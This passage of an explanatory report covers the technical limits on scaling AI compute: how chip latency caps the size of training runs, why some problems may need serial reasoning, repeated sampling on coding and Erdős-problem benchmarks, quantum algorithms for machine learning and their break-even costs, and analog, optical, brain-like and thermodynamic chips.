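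A second limit is latency, the delay before a message arrives or a calculation starts, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine microseconds for each multiplication, including communication. Their example model has 100 blocks of layers with two multiplications each, and every training step passes through them forwards and then backwards. Each step therefore takes 400 multiplications in a row, or 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With four million tokens per step, the run can process about 9 × 10^15 tokens, enough for a model with 4 × 10^14 parameters under the Chinchilla rule. Such a run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and adding chips would not allow a larger one.

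Training therefore fits Gustafson's reply well but not perfectly, because its serial part grows. A hundredfold increase in compute is enough to train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the useful batch size grows only 2.2-fold, so the run needs 4.6 times as many steps, and the model has 1.9 times as many layers. Together, these make the chain of dependent calculations 8.6 times as long. If batches can grow as fast as Xiao Bi and colleagues claimed in 2024, the chain becomes only about four times as long.

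The latency limit depends on the square of the delay, so cutting the delay to a tenth would allow a training run 100 times larger, as would training for ten times as long. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that better connections could raise the limit more than 100-fold without a very different technology. Further growth would need methods that work with larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers. They warned that their results are very sensitive to the assumptions and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

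*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still uses their figures of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the first limit and 2 × 10^31 for the second. A training run a thousand times larger than the largest of 2024 would use about 10^29 FLOP, which is between the two limits. So if developers suddenly had a thousand times more chips, they could do a much larger run, but they would waste some of the new computing power unless the connections between chips improved too.

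Communication between chips already slows much smaller runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers trained the Apertus language model on up to 4,096 GPUs. Once the training ran correctly and stably, communication was the main bottleneck, partly because the chips exchanged data in many small messages. The engineers reduced the delay by combining these into fewer, larger messages.

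*Agora* (2026) describes how volunteers' computers trained an eight-billion-parameter model over the internet. Above a minimum connection speed, extra bandwidth made no difference, and progress depended on latency and the type of GPU. The paper argues that both constraints ease in larger models, because each computer does more calculation between messages. This is compatible with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's warning, which is about runs that use so many chips to meet a deadline that each chip has very little to do per step.

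### Problems that may need long chains of steps

Some of these limits may be temporary, because a better training method might need fewer steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about the problems themselves in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress in reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems requires longer chains of dependent steps, so more parallel computing is not enough. Several people can work on an easy sudoku together by filling in different squares, but in a hard one each square may depend on the last one filled in, so the extra people have to wait.

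Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, provides some support. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class TC contains problems that a parallel machine can solve in far fewer rounds, because the number of rounds grows only as a power of log n. The number of processors it needs grows as a power of n. Adding a list of numbers is in TC, because processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A million numbers take 20 rounds.

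Every problem in TC is also in P. Most theorists believe that P also contains problems outside TC, which would be inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. The best candidates are the "P-complete" problems, such as working out the output of a circuit in which each logic gate takes its inputs from earlier gates. A fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would yield fast parallel methods for everything in P, but nobody has found one in decades of research.

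Theorists have proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can, in a single pass, solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems in TC that need the same number of rounds however long the input is. Writing out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do, removes this restriction, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

It is still a conjecture that the problems people care about are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that mathematical questions, many-body physics and sequential decisions are. They acknowledge that the theory describes the hardest cases of a problem, while most cases in practice may have parallel shortcuts. They also acknowledge that a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough.

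The experiments they cite are consistent with the hypothesis. In 2025 Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that longer chains of reasoning consistently beat generating several answers and taking the most common one, when both used the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. These results show that current systems make good use of extra serial steps, but they don't rule out a parallel method that does as well, because voting is a crude way to combine separate attempts.

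If the hypothesis is right, hardware developers should also work on speed and latency. A model that writes 50 tokens a second will take 400 seconds to solve a problem that needs 20,000 tokens, and beyond a certain point more machines will only let it work on more problems at once. Liu and colleagues recommend faster processors that spend less time moving data, such as the wafer-sized chips made by Cerebras.

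### Trying many answers at once

Spare processors can still be useful for a single question if the model attempts it many times. This is a present-day form of brute-force search, with a trained model supplying the guesses. If one try succeeds with probability q, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% with 50 tries and 95% with 150. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a developer could make 1,000 tries for the price of one. That would raise a 0.1% chance of success to 63%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.1%.

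*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. One model solved 15.9% of them with a single try each. With 250 tries each, it found at least one correct solution for 56%, more than the 43% that the best system at the time solved in one try. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving each problem on every try, 27 tries would have been enough to solve 99% of them. But some problems were much harder than others, and for many the model's chance was close to zero.

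A developer also needs a way to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Automatic tests can do this for much computer code, and proof-checking programs can for mathematics written in a formal language. Without a checker, they can take the most common answer, but this fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right.

An imperfect checker may not be enough for hard problems. Suppose one try in 10,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Only about 9% of the answers it accepts will be correct, and more tries will not change that share. Checkers can also miss correct answers. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its mathematics benchmarks because their checking programs might have done this.

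Epoch AI has since tested repeated attempts at unsolved mathematics with a much more reliable checker. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 difficult open problems, most of them posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none.

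Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. It reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. Astra had solved two under the limit of $300 per problem, which allowed about $20,000 in total, so solving five instead of two took about ten times the money. The successful attempts cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the total.

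*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists how often Astra solved each problem. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts at the other 56 problems. In total, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts on 61 problems. If the problems had been equally hard, Astra would have solved about 13 of them at least once, rather than five. As on SWE-bench Lite, repeated attempts helped a great deal on a few problems and made no difference on most.

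Two details complicate the comparison. The test program calculated Astra's costs at about half the real price, so unsuccessful attempts in the main run cost about $550 each. Adamczewski and Bloom also counted only solutions that cost $300 or less, which excluded Astra's $405 disproof, in the same run, of a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. Requiring formal proofs may also hide some of what the models can do. When OpenAI's system settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, and a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines.

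Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions do not count towards the benchmark, which allows each model one attempt on a fixed budget. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, such announcements often omit the number of attempts and their cost. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from five to 17 came from a better model and how much from more attempts.

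## What quantum computers could do for AI

Unlike Adleman's DNA computer, a quantum computer can represent all the possible answers to a problem with a few particles or circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of both, with a number called an amplitude for each value. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, and a single operation can change them all. But measuring the qubits produces only one string and destroys the superposition. The probability of each string is the square of its amplitude, so a computer that put every possible answer into superposition and then measured would return one at random. Useful algorithms rely on interference. Because amplitudes can be negative or positive, a programmer can try to arrange the steps so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and those to the right one add up.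 People know how to do this for only some kinds of problem.

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that n qubits can store only n ordinary bits. Describing the state of 300 qubits takes 2^300 numbers, but measuring them gives at most 300 bits. Popular accounts often leave out the measurement. For example, Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that 300 qubits can in theory store more information than there are particles in the known universe.

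### Grover's search and the cost of error correction

In 1996 Lov Grover of Bell Labs found a quantum version of brute-force search. Suppose one of N possibilities is right, and a computer can find it only by checking them. An ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average. Grover's algorithm gives every possibility the same amplitude, 1/√N, and then repeats two operations. The first uses the check to flip the sign of the right answer's amplitude, which doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. The second replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

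With four possibilities, every amplitude starts at ½. Flipping the sign of the right answer's amplitude makes it −½ and lowers the average to ¼. The second operation turns each wrong amplitude into 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the right one into 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1, so a measurement is certain to find the right answer.

A larger search of N possibilities takes about (π/4)√N rounds, because each round at first adds only about 2/√N to the amplitude of the right answer. Searching a trillion possibilities takes about 785,000 rounds. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can achieve an exponential speed-up on this kind of search. In a game tree, a square-root gain would let a program look twice as deep, which is what alpha-beta pruning achieves at best on an ordinary chip.

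Each round is also very slow. Heat, vibration and other disturbances easily corrupt qubits, so engineers spread the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and check them repeatedly for errors. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a basic logical operation on a superconducting quantum computer would take about 170 microseconds. It assumed that an ordinary processor needs a whole clock cycle, a third of a nanosecond, to do the same work, an assumption that favours the quantum computer.

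If checking one possibility takes 100 such operations, a quantum check takes 17 milliseconds and an ordinary one takes 33 nanoseconds. A million quantum checks take 4.7 hours. A single processor core would need 9.2 hours to check all trillion possibilities, but 1,000 cores sharing the work could finish in 33 seconds.

The quantum computer is faster only on problems above a certain size. If it needs M checks where an ordinary computer needs M², the two take equally long when M = t_Q/t_C, where t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one ordinary check. At that size, both take t_Q²/t_C. Babbush and colleagues at Google also calculated this break-even time for larger speed-ups, where the ordinary computer needs M³ or M⁴ checks.

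| Ordinary computer needs | Break-even against one core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| M² checks | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| M³ checks | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| M⁴ checks | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

These figures assume that the cores work perfectly in parallel, which they nearly do in brute-force search. In a more realistic optimisation problem with 512 variables, a square-root gain would take 320 days to break even against one core and 880 years against 1,000. Making logical operations 100 times faster would reduce the 880 years to 32 days. Babbush and colleagues concluded that early error-corrected machines will need algorithms with more than a square-root gain.

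### Exponential speed-ups and their conditions

Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published such an algorithm in 2008. HHL, named after their initials, works on systems of linear equations, which many methods of fitting a model to data have to solve. *Quantum Machine Learning* (2016) says it takes about (log N)² steps for N equations, compared with N log N for the best known ordinary method. For a billion equations, that is about 900 steps instead of 30 billion.

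The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained why these numbers can mislead. Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay that the journal *Nature Physics* published as *Read the fine print* (2015), listed four conditions:

- **Loading the data.** The computer has to turn the known values into amplitudes quickly. Reading a billion values one at a time would already take a billion steps.
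- **Simple equations.** Each equation should contain only a few of the unknowns, or have some other structure that the computer can exploit.
- **Stable answers.** Small changes in the data must not cause large changes in the solution, because the running time grows with this sensitivity.
- **Reading the answer.** HHL produces a quantum state whose amplitudes encode the solution. A measurement can give a summary, such as how closely the solution matches another list of numbers, but finding one particular unknown generally takes about N repetitions.

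Even an application that meets all four conditions may have a fast ordinary algorithm, because the conditions also make the problem easier for ordinary computers. Aaronson found this with a proposed quantum method for sorting data into groups. For an error of ε, it needed a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, while ordinary random sampling needed a number proportional to 1/ε². For a 1% error, the quantum method was therefore only about 100 times faster.

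In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, eliminated one of the best-known claims of an exponential quantum speedup by finding a comparable algorithm for ordinary computers. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed a quantum algorithm that recommended products from a huge table of customers' preferences. It assumed a data structure from which a quantum computer could quickly prepare superpositions. Tang showed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. If a few patterns explain most preferences, a modest sample is enough to make recommendations, and the running time, like the quantum algorithm's, grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

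Tang and others soon "dequantized" several more algorithms in this way, including some for clustering and for finding the main patterns in data. The ordinary versions can still be slow in practice, because their running time rises steeply with the number of patterns and the accuracy required. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd also showed that any quantum algorithm can be written as a suitable system of equations, though a highly artificial one. Dequantization therefore can't remove every exponential gain from HHL unless ordinary computers can simulate quantum ones efficiently.

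*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2023) proposed using a version of HHL to train neural networks. Training is nonlinear because each adjustment depends on products of parameters. The method treats each product as a new unknown, which makes the equations linear, and combines all the training steps into one enormous system. A network with d parameters might need about d³ unknowns per step, but this adds little to the algorithm's running time, which grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns.

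*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total time for quantum-enhanced training of an image-recognition network over 100 steps. It assumes that only 100 parameters in the result matter. If only the time to solve the equations is counted, the quantum computer becomes faster than an ordinary solver at about 1,000 parameters, where the calculation takes some 30 years. Reading out 100 parameters with an error of 1% requires about 10 billion repetitions, which moves the break-even point to a million parameters and 10^19 seconds, or about 300 billion years.

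Setting up the equations also requires an ordinary computer to calculate once how each parameter affects the error. The whole process matched the speed of normal training at about 10^21 parameters, where either method would take more than 10^20 seconds, over 200 times the age of the universe. Even on larger networks, it could be at most about 100 times faster, because normal training calculates the parameters' effects 100 times.

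Wolf and colleagues made some pessimistic assumptions about the quantum computer. They used an older, slower version of HHL, because nobody had published detailed hardware requirements for the faster one. But they also assumed that quantum operations take only 10 nanoseconds and that the ordinary computer does only a billion calculations a second. A single modern AI chip is roughly a million times faster than that computer, and using one in the comparison would raise the break-even size about a millionfold.

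### Quantum neural networks

Another approach trains the quantum computer's own operations instead of using HHL. In a quantum neural network, a series of operations rotates and links the qubits by adjustable angles. The quantum computer runs the series many times and measures the results, then an ordinary computer changes the angles to reduce the error. Small, unreliable quantum computers can run these networks, so researchers have experimented with them for years.

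In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that many of these networks become almost impossible to train as they grow. When the angles start at random, changing one of them usually has almost no effect on the measured error, so the computer cannot determine which way to adjust it. Researchers call these regions, where the error is nearly flat, barren plateaus.

In a typical case, the effect shrinks as 2^(−n/2) for n qubits. The uncertainty from averaging R runs falls only as 1/√R, so detecting the effect takes about 2^n runs. With 50 qubits, that is about 10^15 runs, which would take over 30,000 years at 1,000 runs a second. The usual method also needs two sets of runs for each angle. Backpropagation, by contrast, calculates the adjustments for every parameter of an ordinary network in about twice the time it takes to run the network.

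Researchers can avoid barren plateaus by, for example, using only a few layers of operations or building in symmetries. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that these restrictions usually also make the network easy to simulate. The restrictions confine the calculation to a small part of the space of 2^n amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can often keep track of, sometimes after a quantum computer has supplied some initial measurements. Their argument rests on known cases, and they left open the possibility that cleverly chosen starting angles could make a network both trainable and hard to simulate.

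In 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum computing company Xanadu simulated 12 popular quantum models and compared them with standard non-quantum models on 160 datasets. The datasets were built from six tasks that involved sorting examples into two groups. The non-quantum models generally did better, without special adaptation. Removing entanglement, the links between qubits that make them hard to simulate, often left a quantum model's performance unchanged or improved it. These results don't support the idea that quantum effects help with ordinary data, though the tests had to be small enough to simulate, and larger quantum models might behave differently.

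### The strongest cases for a quantum advantage

The most ambitious recent claim for ordinary data concerns memory. Zhao and colleagues designed a quantum algorithm that reads examples one at a time, makes a small rotation for each and then discards the example. The rotations add up to an operation that lets the computer look up the data in superposition without ever storing the dataset.

They proved that a small quantum computer could classify examples in this way, while any ordinary computer limited to the same number of examples would need exponentially more memory. In simulations with film reviews and gene activity in blood cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. The proof does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, and it covers both loading the data and reading the answer.

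Memory is cheap, however, and 60 million numbers take up only about 240 megabytes. Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory needs a similar number of steps and may be faster in practice. Their method also uses up roughly NQ²/ε examples to look up N items Q times with a total error of ε. With a million items, 100 look-ups and a 10% error, it needs 100 billion examples. Even at one 170-microsecond operation per example, this would take more than six months unless the computer could process many examples at once. The proofs cover only linear methods, so they do not apply to Transformers.

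Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data are themselves quantum states, for example from a physics experiment. A laboratory can measure each copy of a state separately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a quantum computer can learn some of the state's properties from exponentially fewer experiments by storing several copies and measuring them together. They demonstrated this with up to 40 qubits on a Google processor. The advantage could improve AI systems that analyse quantum experiments, but language models and agents work with text, images and computer code, which are ordinary data.

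Quantum computers could help AI indirectly by simulating molecules and materials. Quantum mechanics governs how electrons behave, and for some molecules ordinary computers must use approximations that can be badly wrong. A quantum computer could calculate these molecules' properties accurately, and developers could use the results to train an ordinary neural network to predict the properties of similar molecules.

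Quantum computers would produce little of this data at first. In 2020 Joonho Lee, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with four million physical qubits would need nearly four days for one calculation on FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that captures nitrogen from the air. Later methods have reduced the computation required, but Meta's *Open Molecules 2025* collection contains more than 100 million calculations made with an ordinary approximate method. Accurate quantum results could correct a model trained on such a collection, and agents could use the model as a tool. Better materials might eventually lead to better chips, though that would take years of laboratory and factory work.

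### Error-corrected machines in late 2026

In error correction, adding physical qubits to each logical qubit makes it more reliable only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold. Above that threshold, the extra qubits add more errors than they help remove. Several groups have now built machines that operate below the threshold, including a Harvard-led team with a system of 448 atoms.

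The lowest published error rate comes from Quantinuum's Helios, a computer that uses 98 electrically charged atoms as qubits. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* that they stored one logical qubit in 73 physical ones and saw three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 correction cycles each. That is about five errors per million cycles, although with so few failures the true rate could easily be between three and nine. Google's Willow chip had 772 errors per million cycles in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

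Each increase in the size of the error-correcting code reduced errors about twelvefold. If that continued for six more increases, the error rate would fall to about two in a trillion, and each logical qubit would need 541 physical ones.

In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in a block of 20 physical ones, plus helper qubits for the checks. Each logical qubit had 46 errors per million cycles. Storing information is easier than calculating with it, and in a smaller version of the code, operations on two logical qubits went wrong about 70 times per million. The team tested only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A full quantum computer also needs another kind, usually the "T gate", and they have yet to show that their code can supply it reliably.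 They expect scientifically useful calculations to become possible at error rates between one per million operations and one per 100 million.

IBM has run larger calculations by detecting errors and discarding the affected runs. IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates that it said ordinary computers could not practically do. The calculation produced random samples from a complicated distribution, which has no direct use in AI.

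Other researchers later simulated an early version of the experiment using about 159 hours of H100 chip time. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe a revised version with 64 encoded qubits and 314 T gates, designed to block that shortcut. They kept only about one run in 2,600, and accept that discarding runs will eventually stop working as calculations grow.

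The algorithms in this section need far longer calculations. To break even with 1,000 processor cores on the simple search, Grover's algorithm would need about 50 billion logical operations, so errors would have to be rarer than about one in 50 billion. Machines like Helios, which use charged atoms, are also slow. Babbush and colleagues estimated that such machines would take about 100 times longer per operation than superconducting ones. Because the break-even time grows with the square of the time per operation, even the break-even time against a single core would rise from 2.4 hours to nearly three years.

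Quantinuum (2026) expects to have a fully error-corrected computer by 2029. A US Department of Energy competition has a target of 100 logical qubits and 100,000 difficult operations by the end of 2028, according to OKDIARIO's *IBM, Oak Ridge y AMD estrenan una plataforma con 120 qubits*. The search would need about 500,000 times as many operations. The target would be just enough for an algorithm with the M⁴ advantage in the table, which needs about 80,000 operations to break even with 1,000 cores.

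Few known algorithms have so large an advantage. One, by Matthew Hastings, finds a hidden pattern in very noisy multidimensional data. Wolf and colleagues expect the proposal with the largest claimed speed-up for training neural networks to break even only at about 10^21 parameters.

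## Analog, optical, brain-like and thermodynamic chips

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying lists of inputs by large tables of parameters, known as weights. Several kinds of unconventional chip are designed to do these multiplications, or replace them, using electric currents, light, neuron-like spikes or random noise, whereas quantum computers offer no clear help with them. The chips' builders mostly promise lower energy use, which would let a data centre with a fixed power supply do more computing.

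### The energy cost of moving data

An ordinary chip keeps a network's weights in memory and fetches them each time it needs them. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google gave energy figures for 7-nanometre chips in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021). Multiplying two numbers in a common 16-bit AI format took 0.21 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading four such numbers took 14 picojoules from a one-megabyte memory on the chip, and 250–450 picojoules from the fast memory chips mounted beside it. Fetching one weight from those memory chips therefore takes 300 to 500 times as much energy as multiplying by it.

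Better transistors have widened the gap. In the same paper, a 32-bit multiplication took 3.7 picojoules on older 45-nanometre chips and 1.3 on 7-nanometre ones, while a read from standard memory chips took about 1,300 in both cases. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap by academic and industry researchers, says that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it.

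How much energy a new chip could save depends on how many times it uses each weight after fetching it. At Google's figures, a language model with eight billion 16-bit weights uses about 0.003 joules on the arithmetic for one token and 0.5 to 0.9 joules to read all the weights. If the chip serves one user at a time, eliminating the energy used for arithmetic would save less than 1% of the total because, as in Amdahl's law, the part that does not improve limits the gain. If the chip handles 256 users' requests together, one reading of the weights serves them all, so arithmetic and data movement use about the same amount of energy and eliminating the arithmetic energy would save about half.

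Some builders of new chips agree. The optical-computing company Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that even if computation took almost no energy, moving data would still limit efficiency.

### Analog memory chips

Analog in-memory computing does the multiplication inside the memory itself. The chip has a grid of wires with a tiny device at each crossing. The device's conductance G, or how easily it lets current through, represents one weight. The chip applies a voltage V to each input wire, and by Ohm's law each device passes a current of G × V. Currents that flow into the same output wire add up, so output i carries

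I_i = Σ_j G_ij × V_j

A 256-by-256 grid of devices does 65,536 multiplications and the additions that go with them in one step, without fetching weights. Conductance cannot be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with at least two devices and subtract one current from the other.

In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM published one of the largest demonstrations of analog chips in *Nature*. Their chips store weights in a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, and a pulse of heat switches it between the two. Five chips held the 45 million weights of a speech-transcription network and did the multiplications, while an ordinary computer did the steps in between. The transcripts were nearly as accurate as those from the same network run in software.

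Analog values are never exact. Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. The stored weights also drift. In the kind of memory IBM uses, conductance falls roughly as time to the power of −0.05, so a device loses about 43% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming. Engineers can correct the average loss by scaling up all the outputs, but individual devices drift at different rates.

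Conversion between analog and digital signals also takes energy. A 256 by 256 grid needs 256 conversions for its inputs and 256 for its outputs, or one for every 128 multiplications. A larger grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication, but each output then sums more terms, so capturing the same detail requires a more precise converter. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles a converter's energy use, or increases it even more.

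Errors can also build up when a model reuses the same faulty weights, as diffusion models do each time they remove some noise to generate an image. *ASSERT* (2026) proposes changing the amount of fresh randomness at each step to suit the chip's errors. It also cites an earlier in-memory design that was over 100 times faster and more efficient than a gaming GPU at running diffusion models.

In October 2025 Pushen Zuo, Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University described an analog system that solves linear equations and uses repetition to improve precision. One circuit produces a rough answer in a single step, other arrays calculate the remaining error more precisely, and the correction repeats until the answer is accurate enough. The system reached 24-bit precision on 16 by 16 tables of numbers. The group estimated that the approach could deliver 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors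 and use a hundredth of the energy.

In January 2026 a Peking University team claimed that an analog chip made matrix factorization 12 times faster and over 200 times more energy-efficient. This calculation approximates a large table, such as customers' film ratings, as the product of two much smaller ones. It is useful for recommendations and compressing images, but language models mainly use other calculations, so the gains do not carry over to them.

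### Computing with light

If the brightness of a beam represents an input and the transparency of a filter represents a weight, the light that gets through represents their product. A detector that collects light from many filters adds the products. Other designs split a beam, delay one half and recombine the two. The delay determines how much the halves reinforce or cancel each other, so it sets the weight.

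Lightmatter has come closest to running ordinary AI software this way. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) describes its processor, which ran unmodified versions of the image network ResNet, the language network BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Lightmatter says their accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. To get this accuracy from imprecise analog signals, the processor scales each block of numbers to the largest one in it. It also amplifies the result before converting it to digital form, so that the converter can detect small differences.

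The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's ratings for the H100 work out at about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ and the optical processor is a prototype, while the H100 is a mature product. The optical processor showed that light can be used to run real networks accurately, but not that it saves energy.

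Optical parts are also much larger than transistors. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that the processor has four optical cores, each of which holds a table of 128 by 128 weights in an area of 14 by 25 millimetres. That is about 0.02 square millimetres per weight, so holding eight billion weights at once would take about 170 square metres of chip. The processor instead has to load weights in turn from electronic memory, so it still spends time and energy moving data. The package contains 50 billion transistors and a million optical components. The optical components are sensitive to temperature, so circuits have to stabilise each one.

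Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids most conversions between analog and digital by keeping the signal analog through many rounds of calculation. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a loop with 16 tiny lights, a liquid-crystal panel that holds the weights, and 16 detectors. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear steps and send the signal round again. Each trip takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signal settles after about nine trips. Because the loop pulls the signal towards a stable state, it corrects some of the noise.

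The machine classified images of handwritten digits and clothing, and its answers matched those of a digital simulation of the device 99.8% of the time. But the optical part held only 256 weights, about 2% of the network's total. An ordinary computer first reduced each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers, using 12,544 weights. The signal settled within 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers then read it for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise. On a task that required drawing a smooth curve, they averaged up to 11 runs.

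Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version would do 500 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs. They assume 25 optical modules that together hold 100 million weights, run at two billion cycles a second and use 800 watts. They expect such machines to support models with up to two billion weights. At four million weights per module, a model with a trillion weights would need 250,000 modules.

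Other optical machines are smaller or more specialised. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built a rack-mounted unit with nine inputs and three outputs, so it handles 27 weights at a time (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, 2026). According to Dumé, Lightelligence's chip solves a kind of optimisation problem in five nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Optics & Photonics News' *Photonics takes the energy out of AI* describes a machine at UCLA that produces each new image in a single flash of light, whereas digital diffusion models take hundreds or thousands of steps.

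Beams of light normally pass through one another without interacting, which makes nonlinear steps difficult to perform optically. Without those steps, a network can only represent straight-line relationships. Engineers can perform them electronically, as Lightmatter and Microsoft do, or try to build networks that are optical from end to end. Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, call this the strategic choice facing the field.

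### Brain-like chips

Neurons in the brain mostly stay silent and send a brief spike when they have something to pass on. Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips copy this to avoid unnecessary work. In a simple version, each artificial neuron keeps a running total v and updates it at each moment:

v ← λv + Σ_i w_i s_i

Here s_i is 1 if input i has just spiked and 0 otherwise, w_i is its weight, and λ is slightly below 1, so old inputs fade. When v passes a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. If 5% of the inputs spike, the chip needs only 5% of the weights and additions.

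Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, works roughly like this using ordinary digital circuits. It has up to a million neurons, stores their weights next to them, and can send spikes that carry a number. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to it. They reported up to three times the throughput and half the energy of Transformer models on a small GPU, and called the results preliminary. The gain came from the model's design as well as the chip, because the model did not use the usual matrix multiplications.

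A twofold energy saving is far smaller than the gap suggested by the brain's 20 watts. Most networks are not naturally sparse, and sending spikes one at a time adds overhead. GPUs are very efficient at dense, regular work, so a spiking chip is more efficient only if the network skips most of its calculations.

Spiking networks are also awkward to train. A spike is all or nothing, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, which gives backpropagation no information about which way to adjust the weight. Researchers get round this by treating the threshold as a smooth slope during training, which they normally do on GPUs. In 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a set of spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

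### Thermodynamic chips

Generative models need random numbers because they are meant to produce different outputs each time. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress electrical noise and then more energy to calculate numbers that look random. Thermodynamic chips use the noise directly. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes the company's planned chip as taking inputs that specify a probability distribution and producing random samples from it.

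The basic part is a circuit that flips between +1 and −1 at random, with odds that depend on its neighbours. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, give the rule as

P(x_i = +1) = σ(2β(Σ_j J_ij x_j + h_i)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

J_ij is the strength of the link between two circuits, h_i is a circuit's own bias, and β sets how strongly the circuits respond. A circuit is +1 half the time when β times the combined pull on it is 0, and about 88% of the time when that product is 1. After many updates, the group tends to be in arrangements that the links make likely, which physicists call low-energy states. Training sets the links so that these arrangements look like real images.

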